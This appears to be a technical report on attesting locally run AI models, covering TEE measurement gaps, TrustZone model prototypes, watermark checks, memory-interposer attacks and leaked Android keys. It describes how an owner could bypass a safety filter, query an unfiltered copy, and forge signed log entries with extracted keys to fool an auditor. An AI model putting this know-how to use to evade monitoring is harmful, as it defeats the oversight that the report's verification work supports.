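Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two high-severity issues in which the measurement was incomplete. The virtual machine read a settings file after the hardware had computed the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used this file to load additional code that, for example, copied users' messages, and the attestation would still have passed. The measurement also omitted tables that the host computer uses to describe its hardware to the virtual machine. The host could have supplied false tables to gain access to protected memory.

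Meta repaired both. It brought the hardware tables into the measurement by adding their expected hash to the measured image, and the start-up program now compares the tables with that hash. The settings remain outside the measurement, but the machine now accepts only those on a fixed list, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

Restricting the values in this way stops an attacker from injecting code, which was the danger for WhatsApp, but it would not protect a safety filter's blocking threshold. A threshold of 0.99 would pass the check because it contains only digits and a dot, and the filter would then let almost everything through. An auditor needs such a setting to be in the measurement or in a signed record that accompanies it.

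Meta seems to have moved in that direction. Its *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a measurement that covers the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, and the first files the machine loads. Containers, models and prompts load later. Software inside the virtual machine checks each of them against a log that Cloudflare runs, and adds the evidence to every attestation. The log has a category for integrity-check thresholds, so a new threshold creates a log entry, but outsiders learn its value only if Meta releases the file. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private.

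Several other findings concern checks that existed but did not work as intended. The main program could start even if the service's check on private files, such as model weights, failed. The machines that run the language models collected attestations from their GPUs, but nothing verified them. The WhatsApp app on the phone relied on the patch level reported by the firmware when it should have checked AMD's certificate. Meta fixed all three problems.

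The flaw in the phone app shows that the verifier's software can also be wrong. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a proposal for attesting the relay services that pass requests between apps and language models, counts the verifier among the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

Hashing a file does not help much if the hashing method ignores something important. Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp's hashes of private files did not preserve the file structure. Meta left this low-severity issue open, reasoning that those files cannot introduce unmeasured code. Gloria Z writes that two models that behave very differently can have the same hash if the method does not specify the order of the values or takes the hash too early in loading. This can happen without anyone breaking the hash function. On the laptop, such a method could let the owner replace the filter's weights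 without changing the measurement.

Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The remaining eight are low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concludes that the problems lay in implementation and deployment rather than in the idea of a TEE, and expects other systems to have the same problems. This is encouraging about the hardware but less so about what auditors can detect, because the reviewers found these gaps by reading code and deliberately misconfiguring machines. An auditor who checked only signatures and hashes would have missed them.

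### What else the machine runs

Even a complete measurement leaves out whatever else the laptop runs, such as a second copy of the model in another program.

If the weights are secret, the developer can make such a copy harder to run. Gloria Z recommends that a model's provider release the key that decrypts the weights only after verifying the attestation. A second environment then couldn't run the model, as long as the hardware keeps the decrypted weights from the owner. The developer of an open-weight model can't use this method because the weights are already public.

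In a June 2026 post, Gloria Z describes the data-centre version of this gap as one of the hardest problems in the field. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but gives the author's own view. An operator might attest to approved work on every chip while using a small part of each chip's capacity for something else. In the post's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Diverting 1% of the total capacity yields 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That total is the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

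The post suggests several ways to narrow the gap, beginning with counting the work a chip does. Processors already contain performance counters that record low-level operations, and an auditor could compare their totals with the declared workloads. But Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used these counters to recover secrets from protected virtual machines. According to Meta, NVIDIA's GPUs block outside access to their performance counters in confidential mode, so the mode that protects the user's data also prevents an auditor from using the counters to check the machine's work.

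Power and network measurements don't require access to the inside of the chip. Training a model and running one produce different patterns in both, so the measurements might reveal training at a data centre that claimed only to answer requests. Gloria Z is unsure how much detail such signals carry. On the laptop, they would need to distinguish filtered answers from unfiltered ones, even though both involve nearly the same computation, and an offline machine has no network traffic to measure.

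An auditor can also issue random challenges. One type requires a GPU to do a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to hold in memory. If the weights are not there, the GPU cannot load them in time to answer. This could expose an operator who has swapped in a different model, but the auditor must be connected to the machine to send the challenge and time the reply, so the check cannot work during the offline week.

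In recomputation, the auditor reruns a random selection of recorded workloads and compares the results, which would expose false entries in the laptop's log. It would not detect requests missing from the log. In a data centre, all encrypted traffic can pass through a gateway, where the auditor selects packets and the operator has to show that the earlier declarations include them. The laptop's owner types requests directly into the machine, so the auditor has no comparable place to sample them.

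Gloria Z thinks a combination of these methods might eventually set a useful limit on undeclared computing, but says that no settled design exists, even for a known data centre. Setting such a limit is harder for a laptop because it is idle most of the time. If each of the 400 answers took half a minute, the attested assistant would have been busy for less than three and a half hours of a 168-hour week. Even if an auditor could prove that the laptop did no more than 10% of the work it was capable of, an unfiltered copy could still have produced well over a thousand further answers.

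## Whether phones and PCs can protect a whole model

To keep secret weights from the laptop's owner, the protected part of the chip has to hold the whole model while it runs. It also has to hold the filter and the logger, or the owner could bypass them. A less demanding arrangement leaves the model in ordinary memory, which the owner controls, and uses a small protected program to check on it. The choice depends mostly on how much memory the protected area has and whether it can use the chip's AI hardware.

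### Two worlds on one processor

The usual TEE on a phone is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into two "worlds". Android and its apps run in the normal world. The secure world runs a minimal operating system and a few trusted applications, such as those that manage keys. One controller blocks the normal world from the secure world's memory, and a second blocks it from the secure world's devices. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the normal world has to start every exchange. A filter in the secure world would therefore receive only the requests that software in the normal world sent to it.

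TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be an unbroken stretch. Large unbroken stretches are hard to find once apps have scattered their data through memory, so device makers reserve the secure memory when the phone starts and keep it small. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is usually 10 to 32 MB. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, needs about 8 GB, or 250 times the upper figure. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it would still need about 4 GB.

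A phone maker could reserve 8 GB permanently, but the rest of the phone would run worse. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB immediately after starting, which leaves too little for the model. When they kept 8 GB in the secure world on a test board, the throughput of a database running in the normal world fell by 43%.

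Speed is the other problem. Phones have a neural processing unit (NPU) for AI calculations, but makers assign it to the normal world, where photo and text-recognition apps use it. A model in the secure world therefore has to run on the general-purpose processor. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a 128-token prompt and measured 30.06 seconds of computation on that processor in the secure world, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world.

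### Moving the model into the secure world

Two overlapping research groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built systems that run the whole model in the secure world anyway. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first measured a naive design that sets up the secure memory afresh for each request. With Llama 3 8B, this added 11.6 seconds of start-up time. Preparing the software took 2.3 seconds, clearing an unbroken stretch of memory took up to 4.2, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Most of the remaining time went to reading 8 GB from storage. The processor then took 164 seconds to work through a 512-token prompt.

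The improved design, TZ-LLM, avoids much of the start-up delay by fetching and decrypting the model's later layers while the chip computes the earlier ones. This is possible because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order. If there is enough memory, TZ-LLM also keeps the first layers loaded for the next request.

TZ-LLM also lets the secure world use the NPU, one job at a time. The NPU's normal driver depends on an estimated 60,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them could expose the secure world. Wang and colleagues therefore left scheduling and power management to the normal driver and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that checks and launches each protected job.

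The tests covered four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to appear than with an unprotected baseline, and the model then generated text 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. But that baseline also reloads the model from storage for each request. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead on the first token reached 8.5 times in the worst case. Caching the weights reduces this overhead but uses memory that other apps might need.

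Wu and colleagues' system, FlexServe, does not need an unbroken stretch of memory. A small hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, blocks the normal world from accessing individual pages of memory and returns them when other apps run short. Setting aside 8 GB this way takes 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken stretch. On average, FlexServe produced the first token ten times faster than a naive TrustZone design. Much of that gain comes from using the NPU. FlexServe was 2.44 times faster than a version that already had the NPU and overlapped loading.

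The experiments show that a chip of this class can run a protected 8-billion-parameter model at a usable speed, but not that an app developer could offer one on an ordinary phone. Both systems are prototypes on development boards with 16 GB of memory (an Orange Pi 5 Plus for TZ-LLM and a NanoPC-T6 for FlexServe). FlexServe also needs the device vendor to sign the software that runs in the secure world, so an outside developer could not install it alone. The NPU maker's software is closed, so Wu and colleagues had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered it.

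### A secret model can still run without a filter

Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to prevent an attacker who controls the normal world's operating system from copying the model's weights. They trust the secure world's operating system, its NPU driver and the program that runs the model, and they exclude physical attacks on memory, side channels and denial of service.

An ordinary app in the normal world sends the prompts and receives the answers. If the laptop had this design, its owner could write another app that sent a forbidden request straight to the protected model, bypassing any filter in the assistant's own app. The model would answer, and TZ-LLM would still have worked as designed because the weights would stay secret.

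TZ-LLM leaves out denial of service, which makes sense for preventing theft because a model that has stopped running leaks nothing. The gap is more serious for an auditor, because an owner who can interrupt the logger at the right moment may get an answer with no log entry. TZ-LLM also leaves the file system in the normal world. It encrypts the model files and verifies what it reads back, so the owner cannot swap in false weights unnoticed. But the owner can still delete files, and would be able to delete a log kept on the same disk just as easily.

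FlexServe comes closer to what an auditor needs. After each answer, its protected program signs a hash of the request and a hash of the response, and another device can check the signature. If the signing key can be trusted, a valid signature shows that the protected program produced this answer from this request. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the normal world's kernel can still read or change what a normal-world app sends and receives, and can alter the app so that it skips the signature check. An altered app matters less to an auditor than to a user, because the auditor could check the signature on a separate machine. But the signature does not cover any filter, and it does not show how many requests arrived without a matching log entry.

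FlexServe's threat model is also less demanding than the laptop's. Wu and colleagues assume that the kernel is benign when the device starts and is compromised only later. Like Wang and colleagues, they exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service.

Secrecy can still be useful for oversight. If the filter and the logger were part of the same protected program as the model, and the auditor had reviewed that program, every request to this copy of the model would have to pass through them. Together with secret weights, that would largely establish premises 3 and 5 for a proprietary model. Neither paper tests such an arrangement. A filter that is itself a language model would also need its own protected memory and computing time. FlexServe can run several models in turn, as phone agents do, but Wu and colleagues measured agent tasks, not safety filtering.

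### Leaving the model outside

AttestLLM has lower overhead. The approved model runs in the normal world at full speed, and a protected program periodically checks samples of it for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues designed it to help device vendors block unapproved models, and they assume the attacker is someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller, who replaces the model that came with the device.

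Before the device ships, the vendor slightly adjusts the weights of each layer so that, when the layer processes secret test inputs, a secret calculation on its output yields a chosen string of bits. The adjustment barely affects the model's quality. On the device, the protected program picks a few layers at random after every 100 tokens or so, copies them into protected memory, runs them on the stored test inputs, and checks whether the calculation yields the chosen bits. Because the program can test each layer separately, protected memory never has to hold the whole model. If any bits are wrong, the system blocks the model.

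Suppose the model has *M* layers, an attacker has changed *t* of them, and each round checks *k*. The probability that the attacker escapes detection for *r* rounds is

P = [C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)]^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model with four changed layers and four layers checked per round. A single round misses the change 61% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens there are ten rounds, and the probability falls to 0.7%.

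The formula gives lower odds of detection for small changes and short answers. If only one of the 36 layers differs, each round misses it 89% of the time, and all ten rounds miss it 31% of the time. An answer of 100 tokens gets only one round. The formula also assumes that a changed layer always fails its test. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first in four layers and then in all 32. Every changed layer failed.

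The checks made each token 9.3% slower on average for models compressed to 4 bits and 8.3% slower for those compressed to 8 bits. Energy use rose by 7.3% and 7.0%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues compared this with running the whole model through the small protected area piece by piece, which added 473% and 626% to the time.

AttestLLM trusts the operating system, which is a problem for the laptop. An owner could in principle keep the approved model in memory for the protected program to inspect while another model answered the questions. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack and rely on a hypervisor to stop it by tracking which pages of memory belong to the running model. But in their threat model, the operating system supplies information about those pages. A reseller who only swaps model files may leave the operating system unchanged, but the laptop's owner administers it and has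 a week to change it.

Even if the operating system has not been tampered with, AttestLLM shows which model is running but nothing about the requests made to it. An approved model has the same watermark whether its filter is on or off. Putting the filter in the protected area would help little while the model stays outside, because the owner could query the model directly and the filter would have no record of those requests.

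### Devices on sale or announced in 2026

Phones have TrustZone, but Wang and colleagues note that no mobile device yet has the hardware for confidential virtual machines, which Intel and AMD offer on servers. Android does support protected virtual machines, which a hypervisor isolates from the main system. Zhang and colleagues ran their checker on an Arm board in one of these, with 512 MB of memory. Wu and colleagues decided against putting a whole model in a protected virtual machine because the virtual machine needs its own operating system and slows the phone even when the model is idle.

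Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture lets a processor isolate whole virtual machines. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports measurements of models running this way and concludes that the approach can be viable, but that challenges remain before it can be widely deployed.

PCs with Intel processors once had SGX, a form of attested computing that protects a single program. Intel dropped it from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation but kept it on its Xeon server chips. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) lists memory encryption and measured launch, along with SGX and TDX under the heading of confidential computing. Memory encryption and measured launch are weaker protections for this purpose, because encrypting a PC's memory doesn't hide a program from the operating system, and a measured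 launch only records what started.

The most specific document on graphics cards is NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its system for confidential containers. It lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, each paired with a server processor from AMD or Intel. It includes no cards from GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* describes the RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition as a 96 GB card without its own fans, meant to run around the clock in data centres.

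Support for confidential computing can vary within a chip family. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises support across the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms, but some Blackwell products lack it. The DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, uses the GB10 chip, which combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the machine does not support confidential computing, and the limitation is specific to that chip.

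Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (May 2026) announces laptops and small desktops with a similar combination for that autumn. They use NVIDIA's RTX Spark, with up to 128 GB of memory shared between the processor and the GPU, which is more than enough for an 8-billion-parameter model and a filter. Microsoft says the operating system enforces identity, containment and manageability for AI agents on these machines, but it announces no attested or hardware-protected computation for the model. This containment protects the owner from a misbehaving agent, and an owner with administrator rights could probably disable the containment.

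Microsoft also announced the DGX Station, a much larger desk-side Windows machine due in late 2026. It uses NVIDIA's GB300 chip and can run models of up to a trillion parameters. The forum reply does not rule out support on bigger chips like this one, but the GB300 is not on NVIDIA's list either.

Edge modules, the small computers inside robots and industrial equipment, are in much the same position as phones. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* documents a TrustZone secure world on its Jetson Orin and Thor modules. In *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a user asked how to turn on confidential computing for the Thor's Blackwell GPU, and the reply was that it seems to be available only on discrete GPUs (separate cards). The Thor's processor cores are designed to support Arm's newer architecture, but in *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU*,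 a user reported finding no firmware configuration to enable it.

Unlike phones and PCs, an on-site server can protect a whole model. NVIDIA sells confidential computing for customers' own premises and reports that it achieves up to 98% of unprotected performance. Dell and SpaceXAI use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights at customers' sites. In the container system, the operator must put every GPU in the machine into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine, so a supported configuration leaves no GPU in that machine free to run an unfiltered copy of the model.

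A hospital with such a server could therefore keep the model, the filter and the logger inside one attested virtual machine. The offline laptop could not do this with the consumer hardware these documents describe. Its protected area might hold a signing key and a small program that signs log entries, but the owner's operating system would control which entries reach that program.

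## Known hardware breaks and leaked attestation keys

Even if the laptop protects only a signing key, the auditor needs that key to stay inside the chip. This is part of premise 1, that reports come from genuine, unbroken hardware, which has repeatedly failed. Researchers have been extracting attestation keys from Intel processors since 2018, and some phone makers have let keys leak without any attack on a chip.

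### Side channels, faults and memory traffic

An attacker can exploit a software side channel with a program on the same machine and no extra equipment. Programs share a processor's caches and other components, and each program leaves traces there. For example, one memory access may take slightly longer than another, or a value may stay in a cache after the program that used it has finished with it. A hostile program can measure these traces and infer data it has no permission to read. Some side channels reveal only which parts of memory a program used, while others reveal the data itself.

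Processors are reliable only within a certain range of voltages, clock speeds and temperatures. An attacker can induce faults, or occasional wrong results, by pushing a chip slightly outside that range. Depending on the calculation, a wrong result can reveal a secret key or let a check pass when it should fail.

An attacker can also target the server's memory instead of its processor. A server keeps most of its data on separate memory modules, so the data crosses the motherboard each time the processor uses it. A small circuit board called an interposer, placed between a module and its socket, can record or alter this traffic. The processor encrypts the data before it leaves the chip, but how well this protects the data depends on the type of encryption.

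The early cases date from when Intel still offered SGX on ordinary PCs. Foreshadow, a side-channel attack disclosed in August 2018, extracted SGX attestation keys using only software running on the machine. Intel responded with microcode updates, which change the processor's lowest-level instructions. Plundervolt, an attack from December 2019, used software with administrator rights to induce faults and recover cryptographic keys from protected programs. Intel responded with microcode and BIOS updates.

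SGX.Fail, from 2022, looked at what happens after disclosures like these. It surveyed the known attacks on SGX and then examined two products that relied on SGX: Secret, a blockchain with private transactions, and PowerDVD, a program that plays copy-protected Blu-ray discs on a PC. Neither met its security goals, probably because SGX updates took so long to reach the machines in use. PowerDVD is more like the laptop assistant, because its makers used protected hardware on a customer's PC to restrict what the customer could do.

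### Weaker encryption for larger memories

The main attacks of 2025 exploit a compromise that chip makers accepted when they moved this technology from PCs to servers. On PCs, SGX could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory and detect if someone altered it or replaced new data with old. Servers needed up to 1 TB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that, to support this much memory, Intel gave up detecting when old data replaced new and adopted deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

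An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. The processor cannot detect whether its memory holds the latest value or an earlier one, because both decrypt correctly.

This compromise makes it hard to protect a whole model, because even a compressed 8-billion-parameter model needs about eight times the memory that the stronger scheme could cover. Chuang and colleagues write that combining large memory with strong encryption requires further research.

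### Three attacks in autumn 2025

Battering RAM came first, at the end of September. Researchers at KU Leuven worked on it with colleagues in Lübeck and Birmingham. The attack works on servers with DDR4, the older generation of memory. According to KU Leuven, it requires hardware costing less than 50 euros and limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it let an attacker read and corrupt memory protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

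AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which thanks the Battering RAM researchers, announces no mitigations. AMD explains that the published threat model for SEV-SNP does not include such attacks.

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap within days. The attack uses physical access to a server and second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to steal an SGX attestation signing key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel's reply resembled AMD's. It placed the attack outside its threat model because the attacker has direct physical access to the hardware (The Hacker News, 2025).

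In late October, the WireTap team showed with TEE.fail that DDR5 memory does not protect newer servers either. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon chips and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, again with equipment costing under $1,000. An earlier publication had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs had cited the expense as a reason not to worry.

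Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that an Intel server uses to certify its own attestation keys. The Intel machines were fully updated, and Intel's checking service rated them as trusted. On an AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. The program was a version of OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, written to resist timing attacks. The machine had ciphertext hiding turned on, a newer AMD feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory wires from reading it.

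Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. The machine's administrator would be more likely to have that control than a passing technician.

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position on physical attacks had not changed. AMD again ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update can alter the encryption engine, so a change of policy would not have helped existing Intel servers much. At the time, The Hacker News (2025) knew of no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

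### What a stolen key can sign

If the laptop had an attestation system like the Intel servers' and its owner extracted the key before the offline week, the owner could compute the chip's signature, σ = Sign(*m*, *d*, *n*), for any values. The approved measurement *m* is in every honest report, the auditor supplied *n* on the first Monday, and *d* is a hash of a request and response that the owner can invent.

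All 400 log entries could then be fabricated. The certificates would be valid because the key is genuine, and *m*, *d* and *n* would all match, even if the assistant and its filter had never run. Recording the laptop's key in advance stops an owner from substituting a second laptop, but it does not prevent forgery with the stolen key, because that is the key the auditor recorded.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent on real software by running GPU workloads without TEE protection and still passing NVIDIA's attestation. NVIDIA's keys had not leaked, but the researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They had also forged the processor's report, which left the verifier with no reliable evidence of which machine contained the GPU. One of the two applications they tested this way was a front end for a language model.

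A verifier can also trust the wrong machine when no hardware is broken. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden in which a client checked a legitimate server's attestation and then encrypted its data to a different server.

### Forged measurements in 2026

Two attacks published in 2026 make a chip sign a false measurement without extracting its key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer whose parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, once, to install the interposer. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports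 that DDRop is the first active attack of this kind to work on DDR5.

On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read the private memory of a victim's virtual machine. They also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, so that it passed attestation with whatever software they chose. The second result is more damaging for oversight, because the company that runs an on-site server only needs to make its own altered virtual machine look approved and has no need to spy on anyone else's.

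Some Intel server chips offer a stronger memory mode, in which the processor stores a short check value with each block of memory to detect changes to the block (Intel, 2026). The value depends on the block's contents and address but not on when the processor wrote it. De Meulemeester and colleagues conclude that this mode would protect one customer's machine from another's but would not prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of a machine they launched themselves.

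Researchers at ETH Zurich made public Mior, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no interposer, in November 2026. Their page, *Mior* (2026), classes it as software-only. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The team read and altered a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one.

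The team tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135, and suspects that two older generations are also vulnerable but could not test them. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August and planned to deliver the matching platform firmware to server makers in December, so operators who get their BIOS from a server maker had to wait until after the attack was public. Some of the same researchers had already published two other attacks on SEV-SNP's start-up, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior.

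Skyfall, published the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, is a software side channel that lets an attacker who controls the hypervisor expose data from SEV-SNP virtual machines. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from one of these virtual machines, but only after altering the test machine to make the key easier to capture. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack also recovered decrypted microcode patches, and it relies partly on gaps in the fixes for a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025. AMD has issued new microcode.

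Vendors do not treat every side channel as a flaw. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a research tool that traces which parts of memory a virtual machine uses on Intel TDX. AMD regards such techniques as known behaviour outside its threat model and advises programmers to write code whose memory use and timing do not depend on secrets.

| Attack | Product | Access needed | What it obtained | Published cost | Vendor's response |
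|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 servers | Limited physical access | Contents of protected memory | Under $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 servers | Physical access | Attestation key | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | Physical access and control of the kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
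| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 servers | One brief visit and control of the server's software | On TDX, protected memory and forged measurements | $159 in parts | Researchers notified both companies before publication |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Protected memory; forged reports | None given | Firmware fix, with platform firmware due in December |
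| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of hypervisor | Processor state; a disk-encryption key | None given | Microcode fix, with platform firmware due in November |

Sources: KU Leuven; SecurityWeek; Chuang and colleagues; De Meulemeester and colleagues; The Hacker News; Intel; AMD

### Physical access and the vendors' threat models

AMD fixed Mior but declined to fix TEE.fail mainly because of SEV-SNP's threat model, not because of how much damage each attack can do. The threat model includes a hostile hypervisor and BIOS, so an attack that uses them, as Mior does, is a defect in the product. It excludes tampering with the memory sockets, which TEE.fail requires. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

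This division is defensible for a cloud data centre, where the provider has guards and locked racks, and customers worry mainly about remote intruders and software under the provider's control. Schneier on Security still rejects it, arguing that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who could get physical access to a cloud server for a few minutes, including technicians, anyone who handles the machine in transit, and staff acting under a legal order.

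The laptop's owner needs none of these opportunities, because the machine is on their desk all week and they can open it, take it to a workshop or buy a second one to practise on. The hospital that runs a model in its own server room is in a similar position. Its staff manage both the building and the hypervisor, so the hospital could carry out any attack in the table that works on its hardware.

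Some blockchain services have already relied on TEEs operated by people with a reason to cheat. They let anyone join with a server anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. BuilderNet, which uses Intel TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Every machine on the Secret network holds the same master key, so the researchers needed to break only one machine to obtain it.

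After the disclosure, several of these services began to check each server's location, or to accept only particular processors they know are in secure buildings. That may well be adequate for a blockchain, but it works by keeping the hardware away from potential attackers, which is not possible with a locally run model.

The attacks in the table that were published since 2025 all target server chips. De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of everyday laptops and phones not to worry about DDRop, which is good advice for people afraid of losing their data. It doesn't help an auditor, who is worried about attacks by the owner. Most laptops escape these attacks because they lack the attacked features, so the prices in the table don't show what it would cost to extract a key from a laptop or phone.

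Phone makers generally solder the memory in place, often on top of the processor, so there is no socket for an interposer. This makes memory attacks harder, but none of these studies measured how much harder. The TZ-LLM and FlexServe prototypes don't show that phones resist such attacks either, because both exclude physical attacks.

Makers can also withdraw a protection from consumer hardware. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that AMD quietly removed memory encryption from some consumer processors through a firmware update. After complaints, the company promised to restore it in July 2026. An auditor relying on that feature would have needed to notice the firmware change.

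### Leaked factory keys on Android

Android has the largest public record of leaked attestation keys, and many of them leaked without anyone breaking the chip. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for verifying attestations, explains how the leaks happened. Under the older system, the phone maker loads each phone with a keybox, which is a package of attestation keys and certificates. The keybox is normally encrypted for that phone's secure hardware, so a copy is useless anywhere else.

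Android's test tools also accept unencrypted packages, which are convenient during development. Some phone makers or their suppliers used such packages on phones they sold, and anyone who extracts one can copy its keys to other devices. Google forbids makers from selling phones with these packages but has no practical way to check every model automatically, so it relies partly on audits and the makers' own assurances.

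The design also makes a leak hard to fix. Android's rules call for many phones to share each factory key, so that apps can't use the keys to track individual phones. If a shared key leaks, revoking it makes every legitimate phone in the batch fail attestation, but leaving it valid lets anyone with a copy keep producing reports that look genuine. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) gives the harm revocation does to ordinary owners as one of Google's reasons for replacing the system.

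Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, by watching social media and other public sites, and through reports from researchers. It typically revokes a key within a few days of discovering the leak, so the key can stay valid for longer than that after it leaks. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that openly traded keys usually last from a few days to a couple of weeks, but warns that these are anecdotal. If those figures are right, an owner could return from a week offline and pass the audit before the key is added to the revocation list. A key that one person uses privately might last longer, since heavy reuse helps Google find leaked keys.

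A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to do little harm to most services. Criminals who spread malware have easier methods, and they would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked. Leaked keys most benefit people who modify their own phones and want them to pass as unmodified. This group includes anyone who removes a safety filter from a phone and wants its reports to show nothing wrong, and an auditor who relies on those reports runs the kind of service A-SIT Plus considers most exposed.

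### Keys issued over the internet

Under Google's replacement, remote key provisioning, factories no longer hold a secret key that could leak. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the private key never leaves the phone's secure hardware. The maker reads out the public key and sends it to Google. When the phone first goes online, it creates attestation keys and asks Google's servers to certify them, signing the request with its permanent private key. Google checks the signature against the public keys the maker sent and returns certificates. The phone repeats the process when the certificates expire or run out.

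Phones no longer need to share attestation keys to protect privacy, because each phone gives every app a different key. Google also splits the work between servers, so the server that identifies the phone does not receive its attestation keys. Google can now revoke a single phone's key and refuse new certificates to phones with known flaws. Google says leaks affect only the older system.

The change took longer than Google had planned. In 2022, Bires wrote that Android 13 would make remote provisioning compulsory. A-SIT Plus says the requirement began with Android 15, but Google says remote provisioning was still optional in that version and is the only method just on phones that launch with Android 16. Many phones with factory keys remain in use.

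Google also introduced a new root certificate and began issuing certificates under it to remotely provisioned phones in February 2026. It set 10 April 2026 as the date by which those phones would use only the new root. Phones with factory keys cannot switch, so they stay on the old one. An auditor can therefore identify the more exposed phones by their root, and A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable to require remote provisioning where the stakes are high.

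Certificates under the new system are generally valid for up to two months, so a phone that is offline for a week can keep signing log entries without contacting Google, but one that is offline for several months can't. The limit is less of an obstacle to a thief who only needs to forge a week's log, because a key stolen during that week will usually still be valid when the log is audited a few days later.

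### How far the repairs reach

Patches work best against flaws in firmware and microcode, where the auditor can reject an attestation report that shows an outdated version. The party under oversight has to install the update on an on-site server, and it could have a reason to delay. A patch does not invalidate keys that someone has already extracted, so the hardware maker also has to replace them.

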